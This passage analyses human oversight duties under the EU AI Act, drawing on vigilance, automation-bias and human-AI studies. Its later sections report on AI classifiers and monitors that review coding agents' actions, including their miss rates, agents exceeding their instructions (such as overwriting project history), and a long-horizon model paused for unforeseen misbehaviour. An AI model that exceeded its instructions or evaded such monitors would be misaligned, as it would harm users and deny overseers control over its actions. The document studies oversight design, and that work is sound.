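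The Act treats a financial institution's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the institution complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial law. This covers only monitoring, so a lender that uses a credit-scoring system would still have to assign people to oversee it.

The Act places these duties on the provider and the deployer, which are usually companies, not on the employee who oversees the system. For a large company, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An overseer who ignores an obvious fault may still be accountable to the employer or liable under national law.

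### Logs and post-market monitoring

Two other parts of the Act involve monitoring, and software can do most of it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. This post-market monitoring looks for patterns across many users, so it may reveal that recruitment software handles a certain type of CV badly, but it will rarely help the applicant whose CV is being scored now.

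Logs are useful evidence of oversight, but Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy Article 12 without showing that anyone was able to intervene. By Janssen's definition, a record can answer a yes-or-no question when some procedure derives the correct answer from the record in every case within the question's scope. No such procedure exists if two of those cases have different answers but leave identical records.

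Suppose the heating company's log has the same entry on two nights: "03:14:07, valve 12 closed, action permitted". On one night, the engineer on duty received a warning at 03:04 and could have cancelled the command. On the other, her access rights had expired the day before and the warning went to a colleague on holiday. The entry doesn't show whether a human could have intervened.

Janssen says that, to answer questions of this kind, a record must link each event to the relevant legal category and contain the relation on which the answer depends. Here, the link would show, for instance, that the engineer is one of the people assigned to oversee the system. The relation would be that her authority was valid at 03:14 and that the warning reached her in time to act. In practice, the company would have to keep its duty rota, access rights and alert times with the log.

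Janssen presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because a complete record can still be false. A fuller record is evidence of compliance with Articles 14 and 26, but does not by itself satisfy those duties. The argument is nearly true by definition, since no record can prove what it leaves out, and he accepts that it would be trivial if companies already kept such records. He plans to test it by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of information, but has not reported results.

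### One person, a rota or a team

Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" without requiring one overseer for each system. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company can use a rota or a team. The Act does not require the company to give the overseers' names to a regulator in advance. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification.

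Assigning human oversight to "the operations department" would not be enough. Training and authority belong to individuals, and the company cannot show that its overseers have them unless it knows who they are. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists documentation of human oversight among the gaps in deployers' evidence, because companies assume that an organisation chart is sufficient. A chart may show who manages the recruitment team but not who can override the software or has learned how it fails. The overseers must therefore be identifiable people, but there may be several and they may take turns.

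The MASS Code allows only one master to be responsible for a ship at any given time, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule. If two overseers share a system and each assumes the other has dealt with an alert, the Act does not determine which of them should have acted. A sensible deployer would specify in the rota who should respond to alerts.

The rota must also cover the hours when the system operates. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight to be possible "during the period in which they are in use". The heating system operates all night, so somebody must be able to act at night. An employer could instead have its recruitment software hold the results until a recruiter arrives in the morning. Neither example shows whether the person on duty has to be watching the system.

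### Must somebody watch continuously?

One reading is that people must do the monitoring themselves. The best support for this is Article 14(2), which states the purpose of oversight. If oversight is meant for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, a person who waits for an alarm adds little, because an alarm detects only the faults its designers thought of. An overseer must also be able to detect "unexpected performance", which is hard for someone who is not looking. The objection is that the Act requires that people *can* oversee the system and that the design *enables* them to monitor it, with measures in proportion to the risk, but does not require constant attention. Continuous watching would also be pointless for software that scores two thousand CVs in a minute.

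A more flexible reading is that machines may do most of the watching, as long as people can monitor and override the system. Bauer takes this view, writing that under Article 14 a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. This fits the verbs in paragraphs 1 and 4 of the article. It also fits the Act's recital 73, which refers to mechanisms that guide and inform overseers in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. An overseer expected to watch everything would hardly need a mechanism to tell them when to intervene.

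This reading's main weakness is that an ability is hard to inspect. Bauer himself points out that the quality of the output does not show whether anyone could have corrected it, and that the ability decays when the system works well. A regulator can check that the company assigned and trained someone, but that person may no longer be able to spot an error. Bauer proposes a contract in which the provider promises to pay if the human backup fails. His work is a theoretical model, and he knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of such skills as an interest that justifies a payment above the actual loss.

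Regulators could test an overseer's ability to catch and reverse errors more directly by inserting a known error into the system's output and checking whether the overseer finds and reverses it in time, much as an engineer tests a cabin alarm by simulating low oil pressure. The Act's word "effectively" gives them a basis for asking for such evidence.

On the most permissive reading of Article 14(3), measures built into the system are enough without any overseer. The provision accepts either type of measure, so a provider might argue that software which detects and blocks its own errors needs nothing from the deployer. This argument becomes more attractive as systems become more autonomous, because no person could keep up with them.

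The rest of the text contradicts this argument. Paragraph 3 describes how to achieve the oversight by natural persons that paragraph 1 requires. Paragraph 4 lists what the design must enable the people assigned to oversight to do, which implies that someone has been assigned. Even a built-in measure such as a stop button needs someone to press it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign people to oversight and makes no exception for systems with good safeguards. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" can reduce what an overseer must be able to do, but it does not remove the requirement to have one.

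The text is therefore best read as requiring that people be able to monitor and override the system. The concern about unexpected faults still applies under this reading, as it does for a remote ship operator who relies on the ship's own alerts.

### The draft European standard

A technical standard may settle much of what "effectively overseen" means before a court does. European standards bodies are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a system that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Its provider would then have little reason to argue about the phrase's meaning.

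In December 2025 a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since made oversight a separate part of the standard. DIN, the German standards institute, published that part as a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market, and its text may still change.

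The standard has three categories of oversight measures, which are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is therefore one option among several, which counts against the view that somebody must always be watching. However, a standard cannot amend the Act, and the CJEU could decide that a measure the standard allows falls short of effective oversight.

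Other clauses deal with the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and the functions that let a "designated person" disregard, override or reverse an output. One covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. The drafters evidently expect some systems to act too fast for anyone to stop a particular action, so people would have to oversee them by setting limits beforehand or correcting results afterwards. For biometric identification, the draft also covers the independence of the reviewers, which determines how much the second reviewer adds.

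The Commission has promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Its May 2026 draft covers only classification.

### Four arrangements

The three readings lead to different results for the heating company and for an employer that uses recruitment software:

| Arrangement | People must do the monitoring | People must be able to monitor and override | Built-in measures are enough |
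|---|---|---|---|
| Someone watches continuously | Complies | Complies if that person can also override | Complies if the built-in measures are adequate |
| Alarms, with a person on call | Does not comply | Complies if alarms are reliable and leave time to act | Complies if the built-in measures are adequate |
| Sampling after the event | Does not comply | Complies only where a person can still correct the harm | Complies if the built-in measures are adequate |
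| AI monitor, nobody assigned | Does not comply | Does not comply | Complies if the monitor is adequate |

If the Act is read as requiring people to do the monitoring, an engineer who watches the heating system all night satisfies it. If people must also be able to override the system, she needs the controls, training and authority to do so. If she has to phone a manager before reopening a valve, and the manager is asleep, the company has not provided oversight. For the employer, watching the software run is meaningless, and the nearest equivalent is reading every application. At three minutes each, two thousand applications would take 100 hours, which removes most of the reason for buying the software.

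Alarms with a person on call suit the heating company better, at least for some faults. Suppose the software closes a valve by mistake and cuts off heat to a district. A flow alarm wakes the engineer at home, and she reopens the valve twenty minutes later, before the buildings have cooled much. Ships with unattended engine rooms use a similar arrangement.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the software misses rising pressure, it will neither close the valve nor raise an alarm, and the engineer will sleep until the pipe bursts. A simple pressure switch with its own alarm would wake the engineer in that case. The Act does not expressly require a separate source of information, but it requires overseers to be able to detect malfunctions. A provider would struggle to show that they can if every warning depends on the software that has failed. Some pipes may also burst within seconds, in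 which case the engineer can influence the outcome only through earlier decisions, such as the pressure at which the valves close.

The value of checking a sample of decisions after they are made depends on whether a person can still correct them. Suppose the employer's software rejects 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads 100 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, before any letters go out. If the software has wrongly rejected 190 people, the recruiter is practically certain to find some of them and can stop the process. If it has wrongly rejected 19, the sample has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one, the other 18 will probably still get rejection letters.

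Sampling therefore works well for finding a systematic fault but does little to protect an individual applicant. It might still be proportionate for the employer under Article 14, especially if applicants can easily request a second review, although Article 22 of the GDPR may require more. Sampling alone is inadequate for the heating company, because a later review cannot undo an explosion.

In the remaining arrangement, a second AI system checks every valve command and blocks those that look dangerous, and nobody is assigned to oversee either system. The monitor may react faster than any engineer and make fewer mistakes, but the company would still breach Article 26(2). Proving that the monitor is better would not be a defence, because the AI Act has no equivalence test for deployers.

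The Commission's draft guidelines make this defence even harder. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission would classify several AI systems as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, or if they coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A monitor that decides which commands go through could easily become part of the high-risk system, in which case the company would have added to what a person must oversee.

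The monitor could still be valuable as a built-in measure under Article 14(3)(a). The company could meet the more flexible reading by sending the monitor's alerts to an on-call engineer who can override both systems. Her role would matter even if a good monitor seldom led to a call, because Article 26(5) requires the company to suspend the system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A burst pipe in a neighbouring city or a warning from the provider could give it that reason without triggering an alert, so someone must have the authority to switch the system off.

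## How well people oversee automated systems

The engineer on call for the heating system is useful only if she notices a fault and then makes the right decision. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a regulator applying that word needs to know what people in her position can do. Some experiments test how well people watch for rare events, as a look-out does, and others test how well they decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation, as a loan officer does. Someone may be good at one and bad at the other, so a finding about loan officers is only weak evidence about look-outs.

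### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for German submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the job, which *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

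According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, detection in Mackworth's two-hour test fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. People who took a break recovered completely. Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply after an hour, when a message urged them to try harder. Shalev's conclusion that maintaining performance over long periods "is beyond human capacity" is too strong, since the loss was about a tenth and a rest can reverse it. But an engineer who watches a screen all night gets that rest only if her employer plans for it.

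Later researchers have found the decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Researchers disagree about the cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when one team found that observers only became more cautious about reporting a signal and another found that they became worse at telling signals from non-signals.

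Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Suppose an operator reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence averages 0 in ordinary moments and 3 when there is a real signal, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A threshold of 2 catches 84 per cent of the signals and causes a false report in 2.3 per cent of ordinary moments. If the operator raises the threshold to 2.5, detections fall to 69 per cent and false reports to 0.6 per cent. The distance between the averages, which psychologists call d′, is still 3, so the operator can tell signals from ordinary moments as well as before. Klein and Feltmate add that observers may stop attending for a while because they look away or start thinking about something else.

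The heating company would need a different remedy for each cause. If a manager complains about every needless shutdown, the engineer will probably raise her threshold, and changing the manager's attitude may help more than shortening the engineer's shift. An engineer whose mind has wandered needs an interruption. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The bridge watch alarm interrupts a ship's officer about as often, although pressing a button may be too brief an interruption to have the same effect. Mackworth also found that telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline.

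Real overseers face much rarer signals than Mackworth's participants did. The heating software, for example, may fail twice a year. According to the National Academies, people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become less frequent, so in this respect laboratory results probably overstate how well people monitor real systems. However, people who train with frequent signals do better even when signals later become rare.

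Studies that use simple tasks may also exaggerate how quickly people's monitoring deteriorates. An FAA report from the 1970s cites an early critic, Elliott, who noted that studies closely simulating radar or sonar search never found a decline of this form. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. In another experiment, with only three displays, performance fell from the first signal. The evidence that people miss signals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always get worse with time, and a good rota can reduce only the misses caused by such a decline.

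### Judging a machine's recommendation

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, as when an engineer does nothing because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, as when a recruiter follows a low score although the CV is plainly strong. Either can defeat the purpose of a law that relies on human review. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that lawmakers have ignored this risk.

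Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on the oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of the policies expects.

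Some officials trust software too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Others override software in harmful ways. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also reports that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an overseer can be aware of the bias and still have it.

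Green surveyed the policies himself but did not pool the experiments statistically, so his claim about what most research suggests is a judgement. Whether the judges' decisions were harmful also depends partly on which goals judges should pursue. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when software produces a particular decision, so his evidence is barely relevant to people who set limits in advance or review patterns afterwards. He mentions one clear exception to his conclusion, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

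Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", would not leave government decisions to software. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test the arrangement on members of the public and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

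Like Green, Walter (2023) wants human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. He also says the AI Act ignores human error in supervision, which is an overstatement because the Act has a clause on automation bias. But the Act does not expressly require proof that overseers prevent harm.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers had previously asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They trained software to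 predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both.

Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, and paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

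Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory generic one.

Yet they did not defer to the software. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Article 14 mentions only automation bias, and an overseer warned by their employer to distrust the software may reject good advice along with bad.

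The professionals failed to correct the discrimination even though they knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They also had a reason to follow it. In the hiring data, the generic version predicted performance correctly for 91 per cent of applicants and the fair version for about 85 per cent, so anyone who corrected the discrimination could expect to lose a little money. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Employers who want recruiters to correct discrimination may therefore have to say so and stop rewarding them for leaving it uncorrected.

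EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends an integrated system of technical, organisational and policy measures instead of reliance on individuals. The experiment it summarises supports this for hiring and lending, though only a few euros were at stake and participants did not deal with real applicants. It did not test how well people can monitor a system over hours.

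HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar hiring experiment by a University of Washington team. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI advice. Their choices followed the bias in the advice. One remedy reduced the bias by only 13 per cent.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

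Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). They compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together helped when people outperformed the AI, but hurt when the AI outperformed people.

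Most of that AI was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored below about 64 per cent of the better party's results.

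Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. The results vary widely between experiments, and the agents may have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found the same pattern.

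A lawyer could cite these figures against any requirement for a human who can override a better machine. But the figures measure average performance, whereas Article 14 aims to reduce risks. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, five of them seriously. A reviewer corrects 40 minor errors and four serious ones, but wrongly reverses 80 sound decisions, each with minor consequences. Total errors rise to 136, while serious errors fall from five to one. If a serious error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, the reviewer has reduced the harm by about a fifth. The outcome depends on whether people are better at spotting serious errors than minor ones, which the pooled results do not show.

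The benchmark also explains why findings about explanations appear to conflict. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, while Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more when it explained itself, compared with people working alone. Both can be true, because an explanation that persuades people to follow a usually correct system raises their average performance even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. An employer choosing software may care mostly about average performance, but a regulator assessing an overseer has to ask how well the overseer catches mistakes.

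Human oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions people who stepped in when their autonomous car was getting into danger, and users who easily spotted factual errors in language models' output. These people could see the road or knew the facts independently of the machine. Someone who has only a recommendation and the data behind it has little to check it against. The article also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

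### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator protects the organisation that designed or bought the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green, citing Elish, describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

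This does not excuse the officers, who could have investigated further before the arrest. Prosecutors charged the safety operator in the Tempe crash and not her employer, but she is not a pure example either, because she was not watching the road. Elish's term fits best when the person could not have acted, as with a remote master whose link to the ship has failed. When the person had some control, it is fair to ask how much they had.

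Green argues that oversight policies would shift responsibility away from leaders even if overseers were reliable, because leaders could blame the overseer whenever something went wrong. The AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, but an employer can still blame and dismiss the overseer.

### Replace the overseer or change the job

Some readers of this evidence conclude that the law should drop the human requirement wherever a machine does better. Others conclude that people fail because their jobs are badly designed, and that the law should require better ones. The findings do not all point the same way, and many come from tasks quite unlike continuous monitoring:

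| Finding | Did people monitor continuously? | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls within half an hour | Yes, in a simple laboratory task | Machines should do the routine watching |
| Breaks, interruptions and feedback restore detection | Yes, in similar tasks | Redesign the job |
| Little decline in some complex monitoring, but many misses | Yes | Neither clearly |
| People follow bad advice and reject good advice | No, they made separate decisions | Machines, where the decision needs little discretion |
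| Combinations do worse where the AI is better alone | Mostly not | Machines, if average performance is the goal |
| Combinations do better where people are better alone | Mostly not | Keep people for those tasks |
| Professionals take on a biased AI's preferences | No, they made twelve choices | Redesign the job and correct the AI |

The case for better machines is strong for sensing, because a detector does not tire and nothing in the vigilance research suggests that a person watching a pressure gauge would outperform a pressure switch. For appraising, the case depends on the decision. Green would let software decide, with limited supervision, where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion. He would exclude software where the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires much discretion.

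A person can contribute most when they have information the software lacks, but no experiment in the table measured this directly. Removing the person also removes the one who would notice the machine starting to fail. Averages from experiments with working systems cannot show how valuable it is to have someone who would notice a failure.

The evidence for redesign is more modest. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, measured against people alone (p = 0.005) and against the better of the two (p = 0.031). These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can also help. In monitoring, an alert that directs attention helps, as it did for pilots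 looking for other aircraft. The National Academies report that people detect a signal better when they both see and hear it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to designs that merely mention a "human in the loop" to make a system seem safe. They ask what the person can see, when he or she can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. A regulator could ask the heating company the same questions. An engineer can do her job if a separate pressure sensor sounds an alarm in time for her to reopen a valve, but probably not if she must spot a wrong valve command among thousands of correct ones, however well the company has trained her.

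But even the better job, in which an engineer acts only when an alarm sounds, gives little practice and so leads to the loss of skill that Bauer describes. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder. Staged faults, which could test an overseer, would also give the engineer practice and make signals less rare.

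## AI systems that monitor AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of small actions in an hour, and a person who has to approve each one has little time for anything else. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a research-group leader whose agent sorts her correspondence, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests. If she approved every step, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. If she reviewed only general patterns, she might discover only weeks later that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished work.

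Single steps are also hard to judge. In an example from Janssen, one agent reads confidential documents about a pending deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both act within their permissions, but the organisation has breached its information barrier if something the first agent read reached the traders through the second. A reviewer who approves the two actions separately cannot know whether it did.

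Developers have therefore begun to use AI monitors, which check an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them and refer only a few to a person.

### 50,000 actions a day

A hypothetical staffing agency uses AI agents to read job applications, write to applicants, arrange interviews and update records. The agents take 50,000 actions a day, and five of these are harmful, such as sending an applicant's medical certificate to the wrong employer. Reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take about 417 hours a day, the work of 52 full-time employees. Because only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewers would probably still miss some of the harmful ones.

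Suppose an AI monitor flags 500 actions a day, including four of the five harmful ones. One employee can review the 500 in a little over four hours, but the fifth harmful action goes through without anybody seeing it.

The monitor has cut the human work by 99 per cent, but flagging the four harmful actions helps only if the employee recognises them. She sees 124 false alarms for every harmful action flagged. If she lets one of the four through, two of the day's five harmful actions succeed. The agency could make this less likely by using some of the time saved to spend three minutes on each flag instead of 30 seconds. That would take 25 hours of work a day, or about three employees.

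It also matters whether the flagged actions wait for her review. If the monitor holds them, none of those 500 actions goes ahead until she has reviewed it, and some applicants may wait overnight for a reply. If the monitor only reports them, the medical certificate has already gone by the time she reads the report.

In practice, the agency would not know about the fifth harmful action. Random checks are a poor way to find it, because reviewing 500 of the 49,500 unflagged actions would take another four hours a day and have only about a 1 per cent chance of success. Staging harmful actions to test the monitor is more efficient. If the monitor flags 80 out of 100 staged actions, it will probably catch between 71 and 87 per cent of similar ones. This estimate applies only to the kinds of harm that the testers staged.

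### Automatic approval in coding agents

The best figures come from coding agents, because their developers have measured both people and monitors. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

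Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have by default used an AI classifier that allows or blocks each command in the user's place. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this to most of its other apps on the same plans.

As with the lender's reviewers, a high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

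The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring, and they were not working on their own projects. An engineer protecting her own company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But more careful users would still have to do several times better than the testers to match the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

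In the experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so letting either of them block a command would have raised detection from 89 per cent to just under 90. If the classifier's blocks had taken effect only when the tester agreed, they would have stopped 137 of the dangerous commands, or 13 per cent. The true figure would probably have been higher, because a warning would have made the testers more careful, as it does with pilots looking for other aircraft. Still, an employee who can release blocked actions can reduce protection as well as improve it.

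The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking, checks each command that the standard rules do not settle. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Both stages together missed 17 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. At the staffing agency, the filter alone would raise about 4,250 false alarms a day, which would take 35 hours to review. Both stages together would raise about 200.

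Anthropic measured the 17 per cent miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

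If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and had earlier written that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent now approves or refuses Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and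 after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Most of the safety in that snapshot comes from the sandbox, which confined 93 per cent of the actions without anyone judging them. At the same ratios, the staffing agency's monitor would review 3,600 actions a day and put 15 questions to a person. The reviewing agent approved 99 per cent of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users did. That rate would look like rubber-stamping if a person had done the reviewing. Tests on cases known to be harmful are better evidence of how well the reviewer works, and it refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

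Outside tests can give very different results. Anthropic's classifier missed 12 per cent of the synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a British company, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's article *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes another outside test, with a miss rate of 81 per cent in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

| Test cases | Number | Share the monitor missed |
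|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond the agent's instructions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Clearly dangerous commands also shown to testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | Not given | 7% |
| Synthetic actions beyond instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not given | 9.7% |
| Ambiguous scenarios (Machine Heart) | 128 | 81% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how obvious the harm was. The staffing agency could not assume that any of these rates would apply to it, because a wrongly sent medical certificate looks nothing like a dangerous computer command. The agency would have to test the monitor on the kinds of actions its agents take.

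### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Checking commands one at a time is less suitable for an agent that works for days. In 2026 OpenAI began limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It paused access after observing unwanted behaviour that its tests had not predicted. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access after training the model further, creating new tests based on the failures, and adding a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

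To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity misbehaviour, but it gives no rates. When it published this account on 20 July, it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI might not have observed what the monitor missed.

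The user who receives the alert has usually asked for the work and wants it finished, and so has a reason to dismiss the alert too quickly. OpenAI's later arrangement for its research systems, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the decision to other people. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning (the text it produces while working out what to do). If the investigators identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

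The default outcome matters as much as the monitor. A tired user who clicks "approve" lets a command through, whereas staff who are unsure about an alert are supposed to stop the run.

OpenAI's monitoring did not previously cover every case in which a model could use tools, for example to run code or reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that was still unreleased in August, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

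Response time limits what the paged teams can prevent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour may pass before anyone pauses a run. The staffing agency's agents would take about 2,100 actions in that time. An hour's delay may be acceptable for halting a long training run, but it is far too long if a medical certificate has to be recalled.

Developers report limits to all monitoring of this kind. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions alone, but that changes in training may make this less reliable.

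### Deciding in advance

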